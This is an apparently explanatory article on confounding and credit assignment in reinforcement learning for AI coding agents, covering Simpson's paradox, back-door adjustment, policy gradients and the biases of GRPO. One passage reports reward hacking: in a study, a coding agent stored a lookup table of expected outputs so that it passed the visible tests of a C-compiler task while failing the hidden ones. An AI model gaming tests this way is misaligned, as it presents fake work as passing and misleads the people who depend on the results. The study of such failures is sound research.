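# Confounding in outcome-based credit assignment for AI agents

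## Outcome rewards, causal effects and common causes

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a long sequence were responsible for the outcome. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Often the only reward comes at the end, and training then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. This gives undeserved credit to actions that accompany success without helping to cause it. The usual reason is what statisticians call confounding, in which something else, such as the difficulty of the task, influences both the action and the result.

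### How an outcome becomes credit

Coding agents are a convenient example because a machine can check their work. A user reports a bug. The agent opens files, searches, edits, perhaps asks the user a question, and finally submits a changed version of the code. One complete attempt is a run (many papers write "trajectory"). An outcome reward is a number that depends only on how the run ended. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a method for training software engineering agents, the reward is 1 if the submitted code passes every test in a suite and 0 if it fails any. Some of the tests reproduce the bug, and the others check that the repair hasn't broken anything that used to work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe this all-or-nothing reward as standard, but object that it ignores differences between partly correct repairs.

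The agent's action at each step depends on its policy. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, defines a policy as a sequence of decision rules that determine each action from what the agent has perceived and done so far. For a language model, the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible next action. Given a vague bug report, it might assign 30% to asking the user a question and 70% to editing at once, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. Training adjusts the network, raising some of these probabilities and lowering others.

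Credit is the share of the outcome reward that training attributes to one action, and it determines how far that action's probability moves. A credit rule is any procedure for turning outcomes into credit. *InT* (2026) describes a common rule for reasoning problems, which samples a group of runs on the same prompt and compares their rewards. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives a simple formula in which a run's credit is its reward minus the group's average reward. If two of eight runs succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. Every action in the successful runs then receives a credit of +0.75, and every action in the failed runs receives −0.25.

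An outcome reward gives every action in a run the same credit, whether the action was good or bad. Zhang puts agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns, and in a failed run, a wrong command at turn 3 draws the same penalty as dozens of correct ones after it. If the agent asked the user a question at turn 5, that question is not assessed separately. Training makes such questions more likely, on balance, if they appear more in successful runs than in failed ones, and less likely otherwise, so the credit is based entirely on association.

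### Seeing an action and imposing it

The conditional probability P(Y | A) is how often outcome Y occurs among the cases where the agent took action A. The causal effect P(Y | do(A)) is how often Y would occur if someone imposed A, regardless of what would otherwise have led the agent to take it. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two actions can be compared by subtracting one such probability from the other, so the effect of asking a question is P(success | do(ask)) minus P(success | do(not ask)).

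Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use an espresso machine to illustrate the difference between predicting something and causing it. The reading on the machine's pressure gauge is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and forcing the needle to zero doesn't change that pressure.

A confounder is a common cause of the action and the outcome that the comparison does not hold fixed. Kaddour and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives expensive treatments to the very ill and cheap ones to the nearly well. Even if the two treatments work equally well, patients who get the expensive one will have worse health on average, because they were sicker to begin with. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) uses "confounder" only for common causes that nobody observed. But a common cause that is in the logs biases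 the comparison just as much if the analyst ignores it, so it is better to define the term by what the comparison holds fixed.

### The clarifying question

For a coding agent, the expensive treatment might be a clarifying question. Imagine 2,000 tasks, 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard. Asking the user a question before starting raises the success rate from 80% to 90% on easy tasks and from 20% to 30% on hard ones, so it is worth 10 percentage points everywhere. The agent, sensibly enough, asks mostly when a task is hard: on 80% of the hard tasks and 20% of the easy ones. The successes then come out like this:

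| Tasks | With a question | Without a question |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 180 of 200 (90%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| Hard | 240 of 800 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 680 of 1,000 (68%) |

Asking a question helped on both kinds of task, but the bottom row alone makes it look harmful. Runs with a question succeed 42% of the time and runs without one 68%, a gap of −26 points. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It arises here because hard tasks make up 80% of the runs with a question and 20% of the runs without one. Multiplying that 60-point difference by the 60-point difference in success rate between easy and hard tasks shows that the task mix lowers the success rate of runs with a question by 36 points relative to runs without one. The real gain from asking is 10 points, which leaves the observed gap of −26.

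The repair is to compare like with like, and then to average over the tasks as they actually come. With c standing for the confounder (here, difficulty), the adjustment formula is:

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | A, c) P(c), summed over every value of c

This gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60% for asking and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 50% for not asking, so the true gain is 10 percentage points. The raw comparison is wrong only because it weights the same four success rates differently. It uses P(c | A), the mix of difficulty among the runs where the agent chose A, instead of P(c), the mix among all tasks. For asking, that gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 42%.

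The agent currently solves 1,100 of the 2,000 tasks, or 55%. Training based on the raw gap would teach it to stop asking, which would lower its success rate to 50%. If it always asked, its success rate would be 60%.

Javidian and Valtorta state the general theorem, called back-door adjustment, in *An Overview of The Back-Door and Front-Door Criteria*. The formula holds if c satisfies the "back-door criterion". Roughly, c must account for every common cause that links the action to the outcome, and it must not include anything that the action changes. In practice, both actions must also occur at every level of c. If the agent had asked on all the hard tasks, the logs would contain no hard run without a question, and nobody could recover the 20% from them.

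If nobody recorded difficulty, and nothing in the logs can stand in for it, the formula cannot be used and more data will not help. Zhang gives an example in which a hidden coin flip decides whether the agent asks, and every run succeeds. In one possible world, asking always works, and not asking would have failed in exactly the runs where the agent asked. In another, not asking always works, and asking would have failed in exactly the runs where the agent did not ask. Both worlds produce identical logs, but the effect of asking is plus 50 percentage points in the first and minus 50 in the second, so even the sign of the effect cannot be recovered from the logs.

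### The same pattern in real agents

The numbers above are invented, but their ingredients are not far-fetched. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on a study by the AI company Anthropic, the coding agent Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest. (The invented ratio, four to one, is steeper.)

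Difficulty also strongly affects outcomes. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) uses repeated runs by a single model on 45,769 coding tasks, with an average of 4.8 runs per task. The model solved 49.8% of the tasks every time and 32.5% never, so the result varied between runs on only 17.7%. When outcomes depend this strongly on difficulty, any action whose frequency changes with difficulty is likely to correlate substantially with success or failure, whether or not it affects the outcome.

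*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring directly whether asking helps. The researchers built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs, each starting from an incomplete request, and ran two models on every task with and without access to a simulated client. Access raised the share of tasks that passed every acceptance test from 6% to 49% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 5% to 39% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Because the researchers imposed both conditions on the same tasks, task difficulty could not differ between conditions, and these differences are estimates of a causal effect. The gains are surely larger than they would be in everyday work, since every request lacked something important and the "action" was a whole conversation.

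The same paper also reports that, across nine models, those that could better explain the client's requirements after the conversation delivered more working software (correlation 0.89). On its own, this correlation would be weak evidence of a causal effect, because a more capable model would presumably do better at both.

The clearest real example of a reversal is in the length of runs. Failed runs are longer than successful ones overall, because hard tasks take more steps and fail more often, but among runs on the same task, the successful ones tend to be longer. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) found this in 9,374 runs by 19 agents over the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and the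 successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks. A developer who saw only the overall correlation, which earlier studies had also found, might reasonably penalise long runs.

But this doesn't show that longer runs cause success. Mehtiyev and Assunção held the task fixed by comparing different agents, and a stronger model may both work longer and succeed more. They acknowledge this, and with only one run per agent on each task, they couldn't hold both the task and the agent fixed. They also found that agents which wait longer before their first edit solve more tasks, but that correlation (0.68) is also across the 19 agents, and the quality of the underlying models could account for a good part of it.

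### Reverse causation, selection and chance

Common causes are one of four reasons a correlation between an action and an outcome can mislead. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) uses the textbook example of ice cream sales and crime. Hot weather raises both, so closing ice cream stands would not reduce crime.

In reverse causation, the outcome produces the action. Schulte and Poupart's example is that visits to the doctor go with illness, and staying at home makes nobody healthier. An outcome reward comes after the last action of a run, so the order of events mostly rules this out for agents. It can return when the "action" is really a total over the whole run. An agent whose tests keep failing will go on editing and retesting, so a high count of test runs is partly a result of the trouble that it seems to explain. (An agent that asks a question because it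 expects to fail is a different matter. Its expectation comes from features of the task, and those features are then an ordinary common cause.)

Selecting cases by their outcome creates or distorts an association. *Some insights about observational biases and causal modeling* (Perduca, 2022) classifies Simpson's paradox under confounding and treats selection bias as a separate category, with Berkson's paradox as the example. Suppose the agent had asked a question at random on half of the easy tasks and half of the hard ones, and the developer then discarded every failed run. Hard tasks would make up 25% of the remaining runs with a question and 20% of those without. A reader of the filtered log would wrongly think that the agent asked more often when a task was hard. The log also couldn't show the effect of asking on success, since every remaining run succeeded.

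Chance alone can misassign credit, even without a hidden cause. Consider pairs of runs on one hard task, one run with a question and one without, with true success rates of 30% and 20%. Only the run with the question succeeds in 24% of pairs, only the run without it succeeds in 14%, and the rest are ties. The worse action therefore comes out ahead in more than a third of the pairs that aren't ties. A single success can also be a fluke. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of how coding agents fail, cites earlier work on "lucky passes", runs that passed the tests by brittle trial and error. An outcome reward that gives every step the same credit reinforces that trial and error along with the other steps.

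More runs reduce the error from chance. With a thousand on each side, we could estimate the 10-point gain to within about four points. Extra runs would not correct any of the other three errors, and in the running example they would only make the minus 26 figure more precise.

### When the measure itself is wrong

All four errors involve a mistaken belief about how an action affects the outcome. A developer who is right about that can still get a bad agent if the outcome measure fails to capture what people wanted. This is usually called reward hacking.

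*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a specification and visible tests, then scored the finished programs on hidden tests that combined the same features. One task was to write a C compiler. An agent used an existing compiler to get the correct outputs for the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

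Writing the table caused the score, so there is no confounder here. Imposing the same action again would produce the same score, and adjusting for difficulty or collecting more runs would only confirm the effect. The measure itself has to be fixed, which is not simple. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

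### From the logs to the training signal

The minus 26 comes from a pooled table of runs, and an agent will not necessarily learn from it. If a developer credited each action with its average success rate in that table, the credit would contain the same error. A rule that compares only runs of the same task holds difficulty fixed.

Whether the learner took the actions itself also matters. Schulte and Poupart give the example of a hockey player whose injury affects both whether he shoots and whether he scores. The player knows about his injury and can allow for it when he learns from his own games. A coach who learns by watching may not know about the injury, and for the coach it is a confounder. They argue that a coding agent training on actions it has just sampled itself is in the player's position, while one training on runs recorded from another agent or a person may be in the coach's.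 Much the same problem arises in decision markets, where traders' forecasts of each option's outcome guide the choice between the options. Which ways of collecting data and giving credit, then, lead the agent to learn the minus 26 rather than the plus 10?

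## Learning from actions the agent sampled itself

An agent that learns from its own fresh attempts will, under the usual conditions, find the plus 10. Everything that influences its decision whether to ask a question is in its own input, so making that decision and seeing how the run ends is close to running an experiment. Schulte and Poupart prove a formal version of this idea, and the standard method for training language models by reinforcement learning relies on the same property.

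### Why an agent's own experience is causal

The action comes before the reward, so the reward cannot have caused the action. If nobody has filtered the runs by their outcome, only a common cause can make the association between action and reward differ from the action's effect. If the learner can hold every common cause fixed, the remaining association is the action's effect.

Schulte and Poupart's central lemma says how much the learner has to hold fixed. Let x stand for a set of facts that includes all the direct causes of the action. Then:

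P(Y | A, x) = P(Y | do(A), x)

The proof starts from a causal model, which gives the probability of a whole course of events as the product of each event's probability given its direct causes. Imposing the action removes one factor, the probability that the agent would choose A, and leaves the others unchanged. If x fixes the causes of the action, that factor has the same value in every case under comparison, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator of P(Y | A, x). Removing it therefore does not change that probability.

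The learner therefore needs to know only what made the agent act, not what makes a task hard. A language model's action depends on the network's weights, its input text and a random draw. The weights are the same in all runs of one version of the policy, and the trainer normally has the text. The random draw affects only the action, and Schulte and Poupart show that private noise of this kind does not cause confounding. Difficulty can still affect whether the agent asks a question, but only through something in the text, such as a vague bug report, and the trainer can hold the text fixed.

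Observation equivalence is their name for the condition that the learner sees everything on which the acting party based its choice. Schulte and Poupart (2025), in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, the journal version of the paper, ask instead whether the learner could have carried out the acting policy itself. Either way, the common settings sort as follows:

| Setting | Are conditional probabilities causal? | Reason |
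|---|---|---|
| On-policy: the learner trains on runs from the policy it is improving | Yes | The acting and learning policies are the same |
| Online: the learner acts in the environment, perhaps with extra random exploration | Yes | The learner carried out the acting policy |
| Complete observability, as in recorded games of Go | Yes | Nothing about the state of the game is hidden |
| Recorded runs from a party that saw more than the learner | Not in general | A hidden cause may drive both action and outcome |

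Suppose that in Schulte and Poupart's hockey example, the player is healthy half the time, and so is the opposing goalie. The player shoots only when he is healthy and close to the goal, and such a shot goes in only if the goalie is unhealthy. He finds from his own games that he scores on half of his close shots when healthy, and he would score at the same rate if someone ordered him to shoot while healthy. The coach, who cannot see the players' health, also observes that half of all close shots go in. But if he orders everyone near the goal to shoot, half of them will be injured, and only a quarter of the shots will score. In a talk with the same title as the journal paper, they imagine a coach who copies a rival team's shooting in this way, gets the lower figure and wrongly blames his own players.

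### "What if" and hindsight

After an agent passes the puck, we can ask what would have happened if it had taken a shot. Schulte and Poupart call this a what-if question, and the same result covers it. Once the learner knows all the causes of the agent's choice, learning that it passed adds no information about anything hidden, such as the goalie's health. The answer is therefore the ordinary success rate of shots in that situation.

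A hindsight question, such as "I failed to score. What if I had taken a shot?", also takes into account the outcome, which carries information about the hidden state. Suppose a healthy player close to the goal passes, and his team then scores. In this model the goalie must have been unhealthy, so a shot would certainly have gone in, although its chance beforehand was only one half. Even an agent that learns from its own actions can't work this out from success rates alone, because it needs a model of how the hidden state produces outcomes.

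On hard tasks, runs succeed 30% of the time when the agent asks a clarifying question and 20% when it doesn't. These rates don't determine how often asking would have rescued a run that failed without a question. If asking never spoils a run that would otherwise have succeeded, it would have rescued 10 of every 80 such failures, or 12.5%. If every run that succeeds with a question would have failed without one, the figure is 30 of 80, or 37.5%. Both possibilities fit the same success rates, so even a perfect randomised experiment could not tell them apart. The agent can still improve its policy without knowing the figure, because it has to choose whether to ask before it knows the outcome.

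### The policy gradient

The standard method, the policy gradient, adjusts the network's weights in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Write θ for the weights, τ for a run, R(τ) for its reward and P(τ) for its probability under the current policy. The average reward is J = Σ P(τ) R(τ), summed over every possible run. Only P(τ) depends on the weights. Since the gradient of P is P times the gradient of log P, we get:

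∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ)

The probability of a run is itself a product of the probability of the task, the probability of each action given the history before it, and the probability of each response from the environment. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the terms for the task and the environment drop out because they do not depend on θ. What remains, with h for the history before an action and π(a | h) for the probability that the policy gives to action a, is:

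∇J = average over runs of [ R × the sum over steps of ∇log π(a | h) ]

The terms that dropped out contain everything hidden about the task, so the trainer can sample some runs, compute the gradient for the actions in each, multiply by the reward and take the average. This is the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) start from REINFORCE and derive the method now common for language models.

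The estimate is right on average but noisy, so trainers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, a reference value that turns "good" into "better than expected". A baseline b that does not depend on the action leaves the average unchanged. For any given history, its contribution is:

Σ π(a | h) × b × ∇log π(a | h) = b × Σ ∇π(a | h) = b × ∇1 = 0, summed over actions

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A poor baseline therefore makes learning slower but does not bias it. The natural choice is the average reward that the policy gets from the same history. An action's advantage is its expected reward minus this average.

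A baseline may even use information that the agent lacks. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that this leaves the average direction of the update unchanged if the extra information is independent of the current action given the history. A reference solution meets this condition, but the run's own reward and tool results that came after the action do not. In one experiment, a model filled in Sudoku grids one cell at a time while a second network, which could see the completed grid, predicted the reward. Training went better than with a predictor that saw only what the model saw. The improvement came entirely from reduced noise, since the average direction was the same.

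### The same data, with the opposite result

In the running example, the agent asks a question on 20% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones. Suppose the network holds a separate number for each kind of task, called a logit, which sets the probability p of asking. Raising the logit raises p. The gradient of log π with respect to the logit is 1 − p for a run with a question and −p for a run without one. Each success then pushes the logit up or down by that amount, and failures, with a reward of 0, contribute nothing:

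| Runs | Successes | Push per success | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with a question | 180 | +0.8 | +144 |
| Easy, without | 640 | −0.2 | −128 |
| Hard, with a question | 240 | +0.2 | +48 |
| Hard, without | 40 | −0.8 | −32 |

The total push toward asking is +16 per 1,000 tasks, or 0.016 per task, for both easy and hard tasks. The push per task is always p(1 − p) times the effect of asking, where p is the probability of asking, which here is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.10. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to ask on both kinds of task. The pooled comparison gave −26 from the same 1,100 successes.

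The pooled comparison counts every run equally, so the mix of tasks can distort it. The policy gradient gives more weight to a choice that was unlikely in its situation. On hard tasks, 800 runs with a question at a weight of 0.2 total 160, and so do 200 runs without one at a weight of 0.8. The easy tasks also total 160 on each side. Each kind of task therefore puts equal weight on asking and not asking, as a randomised trial would, and the difference in difficulty does not distort the comparison. This works without a baseline but requires the correct propensity, which is the probability with which the agent chose the action it took, given what it saw.

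### Comparing runs of the same task

The credit rule described earlier, which subtracts a group's average reward from each run's reward, is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Its original form also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, and the method became popular partly because it doesn't need a second network to predict rewards. Because GRPO compares runs of the same task, it holds difficulty fixed even before the policy gradient applies its own weighting.

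Several recent papers report that GRPO's scores are biased. "Biased" can mean that the score is an inaccurate measure of how much better or worse an action is than average, or that the updates, averaged over many samples, point away from higher average reward. Only the second problem trains the agent toward the wrong behavior, and most of the reported errors are not of that kind.

GRPO includes a run's own reward in the average that serves as its baseline, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. Venkatraman and colleagues compare this with a baseline that uses only the other runs in the group. With K runs, GRPO's score is exactly (K − 1)/K times the correct score, which uses the other runs alone. In the earlier group of eight with two successes, the scores of 0.75 and −0.25 should have been 0.857 and −0.286. Both are an eighth too small, which has the same effect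 as a slightly lower learning rate. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same factor in a different way.

If all the runs in a group pass or all fail, every score is zero and the group provides no training signal. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore look only at mixed groups, and show that their scores are too low on average for tasks with a success rate below 50% and too high for tasks above it. For example, with a true success rate of 20% and eight runs per group, all eight runs fail in about 17% of groups. The success rate in the remaining groups averages 24%, so the scores are on average 4 points too low.

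The paper's title overstates this result. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group average is unbiased when all groups are counted, and the groups they exclude would have added nothing to the update. Excluding them changes the size of a task's average update but not its direction. Their proposed correction, which gives harder tasks more weight, improved results on five mathematical benchmarks. That is a good reason to consider how much weight each task gets, but it is not evidence that GRPO rewards the wrong actions.

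Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoRPO* that the average of a group of 4 to 16 rewards often misses the true average. In about half of all groups it is too low, which inflates every score in the group. These errors cancel over many groups. Garg and colleagues also object that with graded rewards, a failed run can get positive credit for being less bad than the others. If four runs earn −2, −2, −2 and −1, the average is −1.75 and the last run scores +0.75. Making that run more likely raises the average grade, so it is right to give it positive credit for the reward as written. If the developer wants no encouragement for failures, the grades are the wrong measure. Garg and colleagues never let the baseline fall below a threshold for correctness. Models they trained this way on code did better on mathematics, and models they trained this way on mathematics did better on code.

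Long runs raise a similar issue. Mishra and colleagues note that GRPO compares every step with the average reward from the start of the task, although the agent's chance of success changes along the way. Suppose a hard task has a 28% success rate, but by turn 20 the agent has found the bug and will succeed 90% of the time. If it does succeed, even a pointless action at turn 20 gets a credit of about +0.7, which is a bad estimate of that action's value. They call this a bias that grows with the length of the run. But any other action at turn 20 would have started from the same position, so by their own proof that baselines cancel, the average update direction is still correct, though individual updates are noisier.

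*Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) tested GRPO on five simulated control problems, including balancing a pole and making a humanoid walk. A standard method with a learned predictor of future reward did substantially better on all except pole balancing. These problems have no prompts, so the groups consisted of whatever episodes were running in parallel, and smaller groups did better than larger ones.

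Dividing by the standard deviation is more serious. *SocialRL* (2026), a method for training social skills over several turns of conversation, includes a proof that the division rescales the gradient without changing its direction, apart from an error inversely proportional to the group size. This holds for a single task, but standard deviations differ between tasks, so the division changes the tasks' relative weights. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), with large groups the trainer maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p, which gives each task a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). A task with a 50% success rate has a weight of 2, and one with a 5% success rate has a weight of 4.6.

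In the running example this weighting makes little difference, since the push towards asking is still positive on both easy tasks (0.042) and hard ones (0.036). It matters when tasks share network parameters and a change that helps some of them hurts others. For example, a small change might raise success by 0.3 points on tasks at 50% and lower it by 0.2 points on an equal number of tasks at 5%. Average success rises, but the weighting makes the loss count for more than the gain, so training will reverse the change. Some versions of GRPO also divide each run's contribution by its length, so each step of a long failure gets a smaller penalty than each step of a short one. Because the agent's own actions determine the length, this can also change the direction of the update. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes both divisions.

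### Where the guarantee fails

The lemma assumes that the learner knows what drove the agent's choices. Schulte and Poupart discuss an objection from Elias Bareinboim, who imagines a gambler who doesn't realise that his choices depend on how drunk he is. His intention to make a risky bet is then evidence that he is drunk, and should make him reconsider. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore propose policies that take the intended action into account. Schulte and Poupart reply that an artificial agent is a program whose interface defines its inputs, so nothing comparable to the gambler's drunkenness can influence it unnoticed. This is convincing for the network itself, but training uses records, which may omit some of what influenced the agent's choices.

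Suppose the agent reads a file that reveals how hard the task is, and the logging system drops the file to save space. Without the file, the trainer can only work out that the agent asks questions half the time. Each success with a question then counts as +0.5 toward asking, and each success without one counts as −0.5. With 420 successes after a question and 680 without one, the total over 2,000 tasks is −130, so training discourages questions. The trainer is now in the same position as the coach, and gets the same difference of −26 percentage points between the success rates with and without questions.

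GRPO would have prevented this error, because all runs in a group share the same task difficulty. It would not help with a hidden cause that varies between runs of the same task. For example, if the agent's first search happens to find the right file, the agent has less reason to ask and a better chance of success. If the log omits the search result, lucky and unlucky runs would distort the comparison within a group just as easy and hard tasks did here, and the result would again be minus 26.

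People and tools that alter the agent's actions cause a related problem. Suppose the agent cannot tell easy tasks from hard ones and asks a question on 20% of both. A supervisor who can tell them apart adds a question to three quarters of the hard runs that lack one, so the runs look just like those in the original table. If the trainer treats the supervisor's questions as the agent's own, it uses a propensity of 20% on hard tasks when the true figure is 80%, and the baseline no longer cancels. The average push is +0.1 per task with no baseline and −0.065 with the overall success rate as the baseline, so the arbitrary choice of baseline determines whether the agent learns to ask.

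It is safer to credit only the actions the agent itself sampled and to treat the supervisor as part of the environment. Training then measures how much proposing a question helps when the supervisor is there to add missing ones. On hard tasks, proposing a question adds only 2.5 points, because the supervisor would usually have stepped in anyway. An agent that will later work alone would therefore learn to ask less readily than it should.

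Propensities are also wrong when runs are stale. Some systems keep training while slow runs finish, so the policy has changed by the time their rewards arrive, and Venkatraman and colleagues point out that waiting for the slowest member of a large group makes this worse. Old runs from the same agent are not confounded in Schulte and Poupart's sense, but the policy gradient needs up-to-date weights. If the agent asked on 80% of hard tasks when it produced the runs and would now ask on 90%, using the new propensity without a correction or a baseline gives a push of −0.012 instead of the correct +0.009. Multiplying each run by the ratio of the new probability to the old one (0.9/0.8 for runs with a question and 0.1/0.2 for the others) gives exactly the correct value. In practice, trainers cap these ratios to avoid very large updates, which introduces a small error.

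Finally, an agent cannot learn about actions it never tries, and it learns very little about actions it rarely tries. The hockey player who never shoots when injured has no data on injured shots, so P(Y | A, x) is undefined for them. If the agent asked on only 1% of tasks, the push towards asking would be a sixteenth of its former size, and 92% of groups of eight would contain no question. The push would still be in the right direction.

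### Features that accompany a good action

Even with perfect records, the guarantee applies to whole actions, not to their individual features. Suppose the agent's most useful questions happen to begin with an apology. Training correctly makes those questions more likely, but it also makes the apologies more common, even though they contribute nothing.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this hitchhiking in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and give a formula for it. If a trait is a fixed property of each answer, its average level changes in one update by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each answer's probability. This formula is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, a hidden quality determined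 the reward, and some answers had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no influence on the reward. GRPO training raised the trait's average level when the correlation was positive and lowered it when the correlation was negative, but the trait could not spread if no answer had it.

They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. The formula closely matched the change in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. This case is less clean than the simulation because following suggestions that are usually right leads the model to more correct answers. The apology is closer to the simulation. To find out whether it helps, a developer would have to add it to some questions and remove it from others, keeping the rest of each question the same.

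## Dividing one outcome among the steps of a run

Training an agent on its own runs gives each action the right credit on average, but the credit from any single run can be badly wrong because every step receives the same amount. Training makes every step of a successful run more likely, including those that wasted time, and every step of a failed run less likely, including good ones that a mistake undid.

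*Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) counted steps that received the wrong credit on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. Early in training, about 65% of the steps in successful runs received positive credit without advancing the task, and about 22% of the steps in failed runs received negative credit even though they advanced it. *ProAS* (2026) inserted unreasonable actions into a run and sampled 50 continuations, which succeeded less often than continuations of the unaltered run from the same state. Uniform credit cannot reflect this difference.

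*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the credit assignment problem as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. With on-policy data, the problem is difficult only because the experience is finite.

### Credit by chance

An action with no effect, such as listing the same directory twice, can still get positive or negative credit under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward. Suppose eight runs attempt one task, each with a 50% chance of success, and four of them include the useless listing. The listing's total credit is the number of successes with it minus the number without it, divided by two. The eight results can fall into 256 equally likely patterns. In 70 of these (27%), the two sets of runs have the same number of successes, so the listing gets no credit.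 The other 186 split evenly, so it gets positive credit in 36% of groups and negative credit in another 36%.

There is no confounder here, because nothing influences both whether the agent lists the directory and whether it succeeds. The errors therefore have no systematic direction and average out as runs accumulate. The listing's apparent effect on the success rate has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points in one group and 35/√n points when averaged over n groups.

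That is slow. In the running example, a clarifying question is worth 10 points, and estimating that effect with a standard error of 5 points takes 50 groups, or 400 runs. For an action worth 1 point, the same relative precision takes 40,000 runs. Zhang cites a setup in which agents repairing real software bugs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run, so 40,000 runs would use more than 5 billion tokens. The same runs teach the agent about many other actions too, but each of the 64 turns adds its own noise to the update, even if only two or three decided the result.

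Each batch also changes the policy before the average has settled, so chance errors make an action's probability drift. This hardly matters for a useless directory listing, but the probability of a useful action can drift so low that the agent almost never samples it again.

### Is GRPO biased over many turns?

Mishra and colleagues, whose objection to GRPO's credit in long runs came up earlier, call it "inherently a single-turn method". They add that a late action's credit also includes any rewards the run had already earned. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split a run's credit into three parts. Write μ for the average reward on the task, V for the expected reward just before an action, and Q for the expected reward just after it. Then:

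R − μ = (R − Q) + (Q − V) + (V − μ)

A step's credit is the sum of later luck, the action's own contribution, and the head start from earlier steps. In the earlier run, finding the bug raised the agent's chance of success from 28% to 90%. Suppose a clumsy edit then lowers it to 80%. If the run still succeeds, the edit gets a credit of +0.72, which consists of +0.20 for later luck, −0.10 for the edit itself, and +0.62 for the head start.

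Li, Cao and colleagues point out that the credit in a single run can have the wrong sign. The head start predates the action, so it cancels from the average update like any other baseline, although they describe it as a bias. Luck after the action averages to zero.

Rewards earned before the action cancel for the same reason. Suppose a developer rewards subtasks, and by turn 20 a run is 3 points above GRPO's baseline. The agent now asks a question with probability 0.2 and otherwise edits at once. It earns another point 50% of the time after asking and 40% of the time after editing. The average push toward asking is 0.2 × 0.8 × 3.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 3.4 = 0.016, the same as it would be without the 3 points. But the earlier points multiply the variance of the push by about 26, so the trainer needs about 26 times as many runs for the same precision. It is better to credit each action only with rewards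 that come after it.

Some forms of normalisation can change this answer. With pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation only rescales the average update for each task. Some multi-turn versions of GRPO also count each run's reward once per turn when they compute the baseline, the group's average reward, so longer runs weigh more. In a very large group, this only changes the baseline to a different constant, which cancels. In a small group, a run's own length shifts its baseline, and the agent's actions influence that length. Suppose two actions are equally common and each succeeds half the time, but failures after the first last ten turns and all other runs last one. Before any division by the standard deviation, the first action gets 0.10 more credit on average than the second in groups of two, and 0.04 more in groups of eight. The extra credit arises because its failures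 last longer, and averaging over more groups of the same size will not remove it.

Clipping, which caps probability ratios, has no effect if the trainer makes a single update from fresh runs, because every ratio is then 1. With several updates per batch, or with stale runs, clipping drops some contributions according to the sign of their credit, so a baseline no longer cancels exactly. Li, Cao and colleagues add that step-by-step ratios cannot correct a whole run. If the new policy is 2% more likely to take each of 64 steps, the whole run is about 3.5 times as likely, yet no single ratio comes near a typical cap of 1.2. They also point out that many systems shorten or summarise the history the agent reads during a run, then compute its probabilities from the full history in training. This makes the propensities wrong and introduces bias.

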